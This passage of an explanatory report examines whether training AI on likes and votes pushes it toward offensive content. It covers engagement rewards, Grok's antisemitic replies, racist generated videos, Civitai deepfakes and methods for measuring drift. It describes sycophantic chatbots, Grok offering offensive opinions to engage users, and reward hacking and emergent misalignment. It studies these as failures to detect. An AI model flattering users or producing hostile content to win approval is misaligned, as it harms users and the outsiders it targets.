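Walter's formula gave each existing post nine points per repost, four per reply and one per like, then subtracted its author's average score on recent posts so that famous accounts didn't dominate. Like Facebook's old ranking formula, it didn't account for what people meant by their reactions, so ten furious replies added more points (40) than 30 likes did (30).

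The system never published Walter's posts to see how they did. It compared each new post with every old one, multiplied the similarity in meaning by the old post's success, and used the highest result as the reward:

reward = the largest value of (similarity to an old post × that post's success).

A generated post therefore scored well if it resembled one popular post, even if most other similar posts had failed. The comparison used a general measure of meaning, which may depend more on a post's subject than on its tone, so a rude post and a polite one about the same article could receive similar rewards.

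After about 100 steps of the first long training run, the model started writing the same thing every time, a headline followed by a link. Krishnan and Evans added penalties for repetition, but when these accumulated, the model began copying its own instructions. The example posts from later runs resemble corporate marketing more than trolling. They are full of rocket emojis, hashtags and exclamation marks, and one about a takeover of a food delivery company opens with "Exciting news!"

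Krishnan and Evans warn that a model trained only on engagement may learn to write sensational or controversial posts. Their published comparison covers six prompts and rates format, completeness, repetition and how engaging the posts seem, but doesn't measure harm. Because the model is so small, the lack of visible hostility is not very reassuring.

By September 2026, researchers were replacing the audience with a much more detailed simulation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records from a Chinese short-video platform. The model reads up to 150 of a person's past reactions, then predicts whether that person will like, share, save, dislike or comment on a new video. It can compare the same person's predicted reactions to eight different videos at the same moment,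 which a platform can't observe because watching one video changes the person's mood for the next.

Li and colleagues used the simulator to train a recommender, which chooses among existing items and doesn't write anything. The simulator predicted the star ratings people would give to books, films and local businesses. For books, the recommender picked the item a person preferred 42% of the time, compared with 37% for OpenAI's much larger o3 model. The same method could train a model that writes posts, because it only needs candidates for the simulator to score.

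Training raised the simulator's accuracy in predicting likes from 60% to 68%, but its accuracy on dislikes fell slightly, from 82% to 80%. Both dislike figures may be high partly because dislikes are uncommon, so a model can score well by rarely predicting them. A simulator that misses dislikes would be unreliable for evaluating divisive material, which in the earlier worked example lost only when dislikes were counted.

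Li and colleagues acknowledge that others could use simulated rewards to encourage addictive behaviour. They report no test with live users, and they measured the accuracy of the predictions and recommendations but not whether the recommended items were harmful. So neither this simulator nor Walter provides direct evidence about transgression.

### One listener or a crowd

Training on user approval seems to have made Meta's chatbot and GPT-4o more ingratiating, whereas on Twitter and Facebook, posts that attack opponents often spread further. One explanation is that the audiences differ. In a private chat, the person who judges an answer is also the person it addresses, so praise earns approval and an insult usually loses it. In a public post, an author can insult an outsider in front of supporters, who share the insult partly to show which side they are on.

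Several results fit this. Meta's hearts increased most in intimate conversations. On social media, people shared posts about political opponents more often and learned to express outrage when others rewarded it. Robertson and colleagues suggested that people share different things from what they click on because others can see what they share. In El and Zou's experiments, models that competed for a simulated public's votes wrote more populist campaign texts.

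But approval in private chats can also reward hostility, if its target is absent. OpenAI said its update fuelled users' anger, and someone furious with a colleague may enjoy hearing that the colleague is an idiot. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot advised a user that his wife should be more submissive, and she had no part in rating the answer. Approval may therefore favour hostility towards people who aren't judging the answer. In a private chat that means everyone except the user, and on a partisan account it means the other party.

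Other results don't fit the simple contrast. Training on Reddit's public votes made most models less toxic. When X hid people's likes from other users, researchers found no detectable rise in likes for posts that were risky to endorse, so being watched may affect approval less than the explanation assumes. Advertisements are a mixed case because thousands of people see the same text but each clicks in private. The model trained on those clicks showed no obvious hostility, though advertisers would probably have rejected hostile text anyway.

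Chatbots and social media also differ in many ways besides audience size. A heart and a repost mean different things. Meta's chatbot had a safety reward, while people with political aims of their own wrote the angry tweets. Any of these differences could explain why the chatbot became sweeter and social media angrier, even if audience size had no effect.

None of the companies discussed here has published a test that separates these causes. In such a test, researchers would give the same requests to copies of one model. Some copies would have their answers seen and rated only by the person who asked, while others would have theirs seen and voted on by a group. In both arrangements, half of the voters would know that others could see their votes. The researchers would train each copy on the approval it received, then measure separately how much it flattered the listener and how harshly it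 wrote about people outside the conversation. If the audience explanation is right, copies trained on the asker's approval should flatter more, and copies trained on group votes should be harsher towards outsiders. If both kinds become equally harsh about people who can't vote, the exclusion of those people matters more than the size of the audience.

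## People and companies that use generated content to win attention

A model can produce provocative content without any training on people's reactions. A company can instruct it to be engaging, and its users can use it to make more of whatever spreads.

### An instruction to be engaging

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on X, which xAI owns. According to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, and xAI apologized on 12 July.

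xAI blamed an update to the code that sits between X and the model. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes its statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", and reports that the update was active for 16 hours. To find the fault, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions it identified:

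- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- It should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had already said.

xAI, as quoted in eNCA's *xAI apologises for Grok's offensive posts*, said these lines made Grok susceptible to users' extremist views and led it to offer "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user". So the company thought that trying to be engaging was part of the problem.

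Ablations, which test a model with parts of its instructions removed, are better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because users and the news can change from one day to the next. But xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions together and published no figures for each. The first line permits offence and the second makes Grok copy a hostile thread, so either could have caused most of the offence. A fuller test would compare eight versions of the instructions, one for each combination of the three lines, on the same posts. That would show whether the third line, "keep it engaging", causes offence by itself or only alongside the others.

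There are other reasons to be careful with xAI's explanation. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* points out that a day earlier the company had added instructions to the bot that were different from the ones it blamed. It is also convenient for a company to blame a few faulty lines, since it can delete them overnight. Musk had promised an "edgy" chatbot from the start, so some of the offensiveness may have come from a persona that xAI wanted.

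The episode shows that a short persona description can override a model's other instructions. It provides little evidence about training on likes, because nobody had scored these replies by how many likes they got. Grok wrote what it already associated with an engaging, human-sounding reply in that thread. The public reaction was largely outrage, so a model trained on likes minus dislikes might have learned to avoid such posts, while one trained on the number of replies might have learned to write more of them.

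xAI changed the persona but didn't abandon it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the new instructions still encourage politically incorrect statements if empirical evidence supports them. They also tell Grok not to engage directly with users who seem to be manipulating or provoking it.

### Racist videos with millions of views

In July 2025 the watchdog Media Matters reported on racist and antisemitic videos that people had posted on TikTok. Its report, *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, describes clips that showed Black people as monkeys or criminals, and others in which cars ran over protesters. The clips seemed to come from Veo 3, Google's video generator. According to *Racist videos made with AI are going viral on TikTok*, many had a "Veo" watermark, and each was either eight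 seconds long or made up of clips no longer than that. One had 14.2 million views. CTech describes another in which a prisoner in a Nazi death camp jokes about the smell of the smoke.

Two later entries in the OECD's database of AI incidents describe similar cases. *AI-Generated Videos Used to Spread Racist Narratives in Europe* (2025) reports that far-right figures drew millions of views with racist videos. *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* (2026) describes videos of cartoon fruit and vegetables acting out sexist and racist stereotypes, which also reached millions of people and made money for their creators. The two groups probably had different motives. A far-right politician may post racist material even if something else would be more popular, whereas someone who makes cartoon videos for money has a strong reason to copy whatever has recently been most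 popular.

These cases illustrate selection by posters, but they don't show how much audiences reward racism, because the people who collected them were looking for racist videos. Harmless generated videos also become hits. One of the best known of 2025 showed rabbits bouncing on a trampoline at night, in what looked like home security footage.

Suppose people post 10,000 racist clips and a million harmless ones, and one in 200 of each kind passes a million views. A watchdog could publish an alarming report about the 50 racist hits, even though racism had given the clips no advantage. There would also be 5,000 harmless hits that nobody had reason to write about. To find out whether racism helps clips win views, researchers would need to count the clips of both kinds that failed as well as the hits.

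Even a small advantage could matter, because posters can respond to it again and again. Suppose that each week an account makes more of each kind of clip in proportion to the views that kind earned. Then

new odds of a racist clip = old odds × (average views of racist clips ÷ average views of other clips).

If 5% of the account's clips are racist at first and racist clips get 1.2 times as many views as the others, their share rises to 25% after ten weeks. If they get 0.8 times as many, it falls to 0.6%. Whether the share rises or falls depends on the ratio of views, and we can't calculate that ratio from a collection of popular racist clips alone.

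### Sexual images on Civitai

Civitai, a website where people share generated images and the models that make them, does allow this kind of comparison. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected data on 2.7 million images and 87,042 models that users had posted by December 2023. They compared reactions to material the site labelled NSFW ("not safe for work") with reactions to everything else. NSFW material is mostly sexual, but Civitai's ratings also cover graphic violence. They made a separate comparison for *deepfakes*, meaning here images of real people and models designed to produce them.

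The table gives their averages, with two rows of rates calculated from them.

| Average | NSFW | Not NSFW | Deepfakes | Not deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views per image | 1,030 | 867 | 747 | 959 |
| Favourites per image | 3.09 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 2.54 |
| Favourites per 1,000 views | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Downloads per model | 3,843 | 1,156 | 582 | 1,539 |
| Favourites per model | 569 | 177 | 67 | 238 |
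| Favourites per 100 downloads | 14.8 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 15.4 |

NSFW images received 63% more favourites (likes and hearts) than other images. This was partly because they got more views, but they also received a little over a third more favourites per view. NSFW models also received more favourites than other models, but that gap disappears after accounting for downloads. People downloaded NSFW models more than three times as often, but were no more likely to favourite the ones they downloaded. A developer who counted total favourites would conclude that people liked NSFW models far more, when mainly they downloaded them more.

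The comparison doesn't control for who posted the material. Wei and colleagues found that people who posted several NSFW images tended to have more followers, and they suggest that this gave the images more exposure. Popular creators may also be more skilled. But the NSFW images may have attracted those followers, in which case controlling for follower count would hide part of the effect.

Deepfakes did worse than other material on every measure, but most of them were not sexual. Among images of actresses, the largest group, the site labelled only about 10% NSFW. The low scores may mean that people found ordinary celebrity portraits dull, and not that Civitai's users enjoy sexual pictures but are less keen on violating a real person's privacy. Deepfakes can also do a lot of harm even if their average scores are low. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult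 Content and Deepfakes*, cite a count of nearly 35,000 deepfake models on Civitai, 96% of them targeting women, with close to 15 million total downloads.

Most of the sexual images may not have been transgressive for this audience, since Civitai permits explicit pictures and its users expect them. *Civiverse* (2024), which analysed Civitai users' prompts, warns that the site's culture may skew its results because rival services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly strictly limit explicit images. People who want such images have to go elsewhere. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool gave prompts on Civitai an average NSFW score of 0.286 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.007 for prompts on Midjourney, a mainstream image generator.

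### Whether favourites explain the growth in explicit images

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that the NSFW share of images on Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Creators may have been learning what the crowd rewards, but the connection seems loose. NSFW images earned 63% more favourites, so by the formula for the racist clips, the share would have passed 80% within four months if creators had adjusted their output every month in proportion to favourites. It took almost two years, during which the odds of an image being NSFW grew by about 8% a month.

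Creators may have responded only weakly to favourites. Or the growth may have had nothing to do with favourites and come from new users who arrived because other services had turned them away. To separate these explanations, researchers could follow individual creators and check whether those whose explicit images did unusually well went on to post more of them. Brady and colleagues used this approach to study outrage on Twitter.

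The users rarely needed a specialized model. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of NSFW images came from models that Civitai had not labelled NSFW. For 42% of those images, the prompt was explicit enough for OpenAI's tool to flag it. Users also choose models that suit their purposes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compared the market shares of freely downloadable video models and found that people used some, including Wan2.x and HunyuanVideo, disproportionately for NSFW content.

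### What people pay for

Civitai's users could also offer a reward, called a bounty, for something they wanted. Ghosh and colleagues analysed 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They classed 48% as NSFW, and by September 2024 NSFW requests made up more than half of each week's total. Requests show what people wanted before anyone had made it, while favourites only show how people reacted to what others chose to post.

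The NSFW bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30. The amounts varied so much that the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 cents to $1.30. Some requesters also mentioned further payments in the comments, but the data don't include those payments. A 13% difference gives creators a mild incentive at most, and the number of NSFW requests probably mattered more.

About 62% of the bounties asked for a LoRA, a small add-on that lets an existing model generate something new, such as a pose or a person's face. A paid request for a picture produces only that picture, but other users can download an add-on and use it for years. The crowd's demand can therefore change the models themselves, even though no developer has trained anything on likes.

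Ghosh and colleagues confirmed 323 requests for deepfakes, of which 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were NSFW, though an innocuous request can still produce an add-on that someone later uses for explicit pictures. Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024 and extended the ban to the whole site in May 2025, but the researchers still found deepfake bounties there at the time of writing.

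### Reward models for images

Reactions on image sites can also become training data. *ImageGem* (2025) gathered emoji reactions from Civitai into a dataset for personalizing image models. A reward model trained on such reactions could learn that explicit images earn more hearts, unless its developers removed those images or corrected for the difference.

Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Reward*, describe a reward model that Picsart, an image-editing platform, trained on its own users' behaviour. They measured an image's popularity by how often other people remixed it, meaning they reused it in their own edits. The data reflected the choices of 1.5 million users, far more people than earlier image reward models had relied on: 24 annotators for ImageReward, 57 for the data behind HPS v2, and about 6,400 volunteers for PickScore.

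The training data paired a popular image with an unpopular one from the same prompt. Popular images were in the top 1% for remixes over ten months or had been remixed by a leading creator. Unpopular images had no remixes, though many people had seen them. Picsart had posted all the images under a single profile, so differences in followers couldn't affect the result. This design avoids several problems with the Civitai averages.

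The resulting model picked the more popular image in new pairs 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% for PickScore and about 60% for the other two. A standard measure of how well an image fits its prompt scored 51.9%, barely better than guessing. The researchers then used the reward model to select images for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. For each prompt, they trained it on the images with the highest and lowest predicted popularity, marking the lowest as an example to avoid. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the original on predicted popularity for 76% of prompts, but higher on fit to the prompt for only about 44%, so optimizing for popularity had made it slightly worse at drawing what people asked for.

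Picsart's experiment can't show whether popularity favours sexualized pictures, because the company removed mature images before training. The prompts that set its data apart from other collections were about backgrounds, flowers, interior design and fashion. That reflects the site's purpose as well as the filter, since a flower is more useful than a shocking scene in someone else's design. The data could still have favoured revealing clothes if the pictures were mild enough to pass the filter. Isajanyan and colleagues' tests wouldn't reveal such a preference, because they measured popularity, attractiveness and fit to the prompt.

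The same pairing method could answer the question on a site that allows explicit images. Researchers would compare images that came from the same prompt and had similar numbers of views, then check whether the more sexual one usually won. They could also have existing reward models score two versions of a portrait that differ only in how revealing the clothes are. If the more revealing version consistently scored higher, the model would be rewarding revealing clothes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

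### Feeds made entirely of generated video

In September 2025 Meta launched a feed that contains only AI-generated videos, and OpenAI ran a similar one in its Sora app. A company that runs such a feed has unusual control, because it can block a video from being made as well as decide who sees it.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the signals that could affect a video's ranking, including views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, the author's past success and the user's own activity. OpenAI said it designed the ranking to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. It excluded graphic sexual content, graphic violence, hateful content and low-quality posts that were mainly "engagement bait".

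These rules would have limited the reward for shock. A hateful video that OpenAI caught would get no reward, however many people liked it. Requests to see less could also count against divisive videos, as dislikes did in the example of the edgy joke. But OpenAI did not publish the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell whether a hundred such requests would outweigh a hundred likes. The rules also allowed videos that came close to breaking them, the kind of content that Zuckerberg said got the most engagement on Facebook.

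The emphasis on participation seems to have affected how people used the app. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers say that nearly all users made something on their first day and 70% did so when they returned. The figures don't measure whether the videos were offensive. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's page.

Meta has said less about its feed, Vibes. *Introducing Vibes* (2025) says only that the feed will become "more personalized over time". According to Neowin's *Meta launches Vibes video feed for AI-generated content, because why not*, users can like, remix, comment on and share a video, or rate it "Good" or "Bad". If Meta uses these ratings to rank videos, they would be a clearer sign of approval than viewing time.

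Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* links to separate explanations for dozens of Facebook and Instagram features, but none for Vibes. Its general account says that Meta's systems select what people are most likely to engage with, and that negative reactions or a prediction that a post is objectionable can lower its rank. Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026). Social Media Today reports that the first version was available in Brazil and Mexico.

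## How to measure a drift towards transgressive content

Companies publish so little of the evidence that outsiders have struggled to tell whether training on approval made these products cruder. A team that trains on approval has the votes, the reward model, every version of the generative model and its user records. It needs to check all four, because it can't identify the cause of a rise in crude output from the output alone.

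The team should first write down what counts as transgressive for its audience and give each kind a separate label. Flattery and false claims need their own labels.

### Preference data

To find out what the crowd rewarded, the team can fit a regression to its choices. Movva and colleagues did this with features that a sparse autoencoder had found, but a team worried about transgression can pick the features itself:

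P(A wins) = σ(a + b₁ × insult + b₂ × sexual content + b₃ × refusal + c × length).

Each feature is the amount in answer A minus the amount in answer B. If b₁ is positive, the more insulting answer wins more often when the two answers match in length and the other features.

The team should fit the regression separately for prompts that asked for transgressive content and prompts that didn't. Suppose 1,000 pairs of answers each contain one insulting answer. In 800 of them, the user asked for a comic insult, and the insulting answer wins 80% of the time. In the other 200, the user asked for something ordinary, and the insulting answer wins 20% of the time. The pooled win rate is 68%, which looks like a general preference for insults, although people rejected most of the insults they hadn't asked for.

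A regression tests only the features that researchers thought to include. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find others. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles. This method works backwards from the judgments to the principles. A language model reads each pair of answers and suggests principles that might explain why people chose one over the other, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method groups similar suggestions, takes one from each group, and has a model apply each of those principles to the whole dataset. It then keeps the principles that best reproduce people's choices.

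In one test the researchers reversed a set of human preferences to simulate a crowd with the opposite tastes. A model without the principles matched 34% of the reversed choices, and one with principles drawn from half the data matched 61% of the other half. The method can therefore partly describe tastes that differ from the judging model's default predictions, which matters if that model predicts that everyone dislikes insults. But by default the method discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. Insults are much rarer than that in ordinary chat data, so the team would have to lower the limit.

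Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, test a fixed list of 40 traits instead. A judge model decides which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, or that the trait doesn't apply. The main measure is

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance,

where agreement is how often people chose the answer with more of the trait, and relevance is the share of pairs to which the trait applies. The table gives agreement, calculated from their results, for Arena, PRISM and MultiPref, a dataset of choices by recruited annotators.

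| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More offensive | 87% | 15% | 29% |
| Suggests illegal activities | 71% | 30% | 39% |
| Refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |

Offensiveness applied to only 70 of 10,000 pairs of answers from Arena. Voters chose the more offensive answer in 87% of those 70 pairs, but the trait's strength is only 0.005 because it applied so rarely. Structured formatting, which applied to most pairs, has a strength of 0.17. A team that sorted traits by strength could easily miss offensiveness. That would be risky, because the experiment with 1,000 reversed votes showed that a small number of votes can have a large effect on a reward model.

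The 87% comes from 70 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 77% to 93%. It also doesn't prove that Arena's voters enjoy offence, because refusals and users' own requests could explain much of it, as with the toxic answers in the earlier Arena comparison. Findeis and colleagues checked their judge against human labels for ten traits, but not for offensiveness. The team should read all 70 pairs, which would take an afternoon.

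### Reward models

To test whether a reward model favors edginess, the team can use it to score pairs of texts that differ only in edginess. Comparing the average scores of existing crude and clean answers would mislead, because the crude ones may also be shorter, sloppier or about different subjects.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) has a language model rewrite each text to change only one quality, but the rewrites also bring unwanted changes. In one test, the model was supposed to change only whether a film review started with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The researchers therefore have the model reverse the change in a second rewrite, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, which correctly suggests that the opening letter made no difference.

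To test edginess, the team would have a model clean up a crude joke, make the clean version crude again, and compare the clean version with the new crude one. It would also start from clean jokes, because adding crudeness and removing it can have different effects. The method assumes that the model's unwanted changes are the same in both directions. This assumption may fail because a model with safety training may be good at removing insults but write weak ones. Human writers could produce some of the pairs as a check.

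The team can use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert a gap in scores into a predicted win rate. If the crude version scores 0.2 higher, for example, the formula predicts that it will win 55% of the time. The team should then ask people to choose between the same pairs. If people reject the crude version but the reward model scores it higher, the danger is reward hacking. If people also prefer the crude version, the problem is the crowd's taste.

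It also helps to know how much edginess matters relative to other qualities. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) changes one attribute of an answer at a time and checks whether it still beats the competing answer. In its example of advice about a school exam, a vaguer version scored lower but still won, while a version that encouraged cheating lost. *RewardExplainer* (2026) can suggest which attributes to test. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six possible biases in one reward model.

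### Trained models

The team should compare the outputs of model versions optimized with increasing strength, because a reward model's scores don't show what a generative model will write after training on them. They can produce these versions by saving the model at several stages of training, lowering β, or raising n in best-of-n sampling. If optimizing for approval is causing the drift, transgression should generally rise as the optimization gets stronger. A jump at a single stage could be an accident of training.

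Fine-tuning of any kind can change a model's behaviour, so comparing the tuned model with the starting model isn't enough to show that optimizing for approval caused a drift. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written text. A team measuring drift therefore needs several extra copies of the model for comparison.

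| Comparison with the copy trained on approval | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| The starting model | The total change |
| A copy trained on the same pairs with the choices shuffled | The effect of people's choices, without that of fine-tuning |
| A copy trained on real choices between answers of similar length | How much of the change comes from length |
| A copy trained on real choices, with each topic equally common | How much comes from the mix of topics |

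Length needs its own control because it can pass for popularity, as it did in the experiment with short, popular tweets.

Each copy should answer both ordinary and provocative prompts, and the team should report the two sets of results separately. Provocative prompts mainly measure compliance, whereas ordinary ones show whether the model offends people who didn't ask for offensive content. Offence is rare on ordinary prompts, so small tests often find none. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o on 500 Arena prompts, after removing offensive prompts. In nearly 5,000 comparisons, their main judge never found one answer more offensive than the other. If a single model gives no offensive answers to 500 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

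### How many outputs to compare

In El and Zou's experiment, the share of Qwen's posts that encouraged harm rose from 1.60% to 1.86%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (80% power) with a test at the 5% level, the number of outputs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0160 and p₂ = 0.0186, the bracket is 0.0340 and the squared difference is 0.00000676, so n is about 39,000 posts per group. El and Zou had 1,024 posts per group, and a test with that many would detect such a rise only about 7% of the time. Detecting a doubling from 1.6% to 3.2% would take about 1,400 posts per group.

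A relative increase hides this difficulty. All three rows in the next table describe a rise of 16%.

| Rate before | Rate after | Extra cases per 100,000 outputs | Outputs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18.6% | 2,600 | 3,300 |
| 1.6% | 1.86% | 260 | 39,000 |
| 0.16% | 0.186% | 26 | 400,000 |

A team should report the number of extra cases alongside any percentage increase. A small number can still matter if each case is serious, for example if the model gives advice that helps someone harm themselves.

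The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. Forty answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than answers to forty different prompts. If the correlation between answers to one prompt is 0.1, the team would need almost five times as many outputs.

### Signals inside the model

Rare harms take many outputs to detect, so researchers have looked for earlier signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lambert describes persona vectors, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that finds a direction in the activations for each character trait.

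*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives the calculation. Researchers have a model answer the same questions with the trait and without it. A second model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only pairs in which the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores less. They average the activations over each answer, and then

persona vector = average of (activations with the trait − activations without it).

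A team could build a persona vector for insults and measure how far each version of its model has moved along it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors predict the changes in character that narrow fine-tuning produces. Adding a persona vector to a model's activations also brings out the trait it represents, and subtracting it suppresses that trait.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched a model's internal activations for what had changed in training, rather than choosing a trait in advance. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong advice about car repairs, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 prompts before and after the narrow training, and took the 1,000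 features that had risen most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused bad behaviour. In the misaligned models, they weakened the most promising ones to see whether the bad behaviour decreased.

The most influential feature responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Increases in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. The feature also gave an early warning, as it was already clearly more active when 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which the behaviour test found no misalignment. In the mixtures they tested, misaligned behaviour first appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for computer code.

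The separation was perfect partly because the researchers picked the feature for rising in many of the same models. They also point out that this was an easy case, with a known fault and a short training period. Their test covers malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, so a model could become much ruder without failing it. The bad answers came from deliberately faulty data or rewards, so the result doesn't show that training on likes would activate the same feature.

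Several of the other influential features concern sarcasm, and one responds to scathing reviews. A model trained to be funny might activate these features more without becoming harmful, so a rise in their activation is only a reason to examine the model's outputs more closely.

Two 2026 papers tested how far such signals can be trusted. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that vectors from early in one model's pretraining still steered the finished model, which suggests that a team can compute a vector once and reuse it on later versions. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that the standard method can't extract some traits, and it leaves open whether its results hold for other models and after fine-tuning.

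Different tools can also find different directions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) examined a model trained on risky financial advice and found one feature that accounted for most of its misalignment. That feature's cosine similarity to a toxic-persona direction was only 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) sets the harder task of predicting unintended behaviour from the data before training. Such predictions would let a team screen a batch of votes before using it.

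### The live product

In a live product, the team should randomly assign users to the old or new model and record not only likes but also complaints, blocks, requests for a different answer and departures. Chai's results suggest that requests for a different answer are especially worth recording. Some weeks later, the team should ask a sample from both groups, including people who have left, whether they want more conversations like the ones they had.

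Excluding the people who left could reverse the result, as it did in the edgy joke example. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so the complaint button must look the same in both groups.

Averages can hide harm to a few users, as they did when a chatbot targeted only 2% of its users. So the team should examine results separately for different kinds of user, and have people read a random sample of conversations from each group. Reading that sample is also the best way to find hostility towards people outside the conversation, who can't complain because they will never see it.

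Complaints are so rare that small changes in their rate are measurable only in a product with many users. Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 complaints per 1,000 users would take about 430,000 users in each group.

### When the labels are wrong

Most of these checks depend on a person or a classifier deciding which texts are transgressive. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. The raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, although the researchers had deliberately included many borderline ones. When Google's Perspective classifier rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed.

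One problem is that people interpret the word "toxic" differently. In a pilot survey, about one in ten said they considered whether a comment was off-topic or unconstructive, which has little to do with transgression. Raters need narrower questions, such as whether a text insults someone.

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) found that language models matched about 90% of human verdicts on sets in which half the comments broke the rules. Suppose such a model correctly classifies 90% of harmful texts and 90% of harmless ones, and 160 of 10,000 outputs are transgressive. It will flag 144 transgressive outputs and 984 harmless ones, so about seven flags in eight will be wrong.

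These errors also increase the sample needed. If a classifier misses 40% of real cases, as GPT-4o did in El and Zou's small check, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, detecting a true rise from 1.60% to 1.86% takes about 130,000 outputs per group instead of 39,000.

Errors that change during training are worse, because they can look like drift. If a model becomes more playful and false alarms rise from 1.0% to 1.3% of its outputs, the measured rate rises by 0.3 percentage points even though the model is no more offensive. Satire is a likely cause, since a classifier may mistake a parody of a bigot for actual bigotry. Wang and colleagues had their grader put satirical and absurd answers in a separate category, which would help here. Changing errors can also hide a real drift. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors do worse on text from newer language models, which have larger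 vocabularies.

Dialect causes similar errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) cites early work by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) cites studies in which moderation systems wrongly flagged both slurs reclaimed by the targeted group and replies that challenge hate. A model that learns to write like its users could therefore appear to become more toxic just by adopting their dialect.

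Adding more classifiers helps less when they make the same errors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four language models that each did very well on a standard hate-speech test. All four were wrong about the same text 9.5 times more often than if their errors were independent, and a majority vote would repeat these shared errors. Most of the shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models counted as hate speech more readily than the test did.

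A judge may also share biases with the model it is judging, especially if both come from the same company. Findeis and colleagues checked this by replacing their Gemini judge with a Claude one. The Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.47), while the Claude judge rated it less polite (−0.22). The Claude judge gave all ten models lower marks for politeness, so favouritism is at most part of the explanation. Still, a team that used only one of these judges could report a change in tone that the other judge's ratings would not support.

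The best safeguard is to have people label a random sample of outputs from every version of the model, including outputs the classifier passed, without knowing which version produced them. The team can then estimate the classifier's errors for each version and correct the rates. The raters should include both the product's usual audience and people from groups that its jokes and insults tend to target. Kumar and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. The team should report the groups' ratings separately, because an average over all raters would hide cases where most users find a text funny but the people it mocks find it hateful.

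## How to counter the drift

A team that has measured a drift can change the reactions it collects, how it counts them, the objective it trains the model on, or the output it lets people see. Which of these to change depends on whether the drift comes from the crowd's taste or from the reward model's mistakes. Each remedy also gives someone the power to decide what is unacceptable.

### Collecting different reactions

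The simplest change is to subtract dislikes from likes, but the team must then choose how much a dislike counts:

score = like rate − w × dislike rate.

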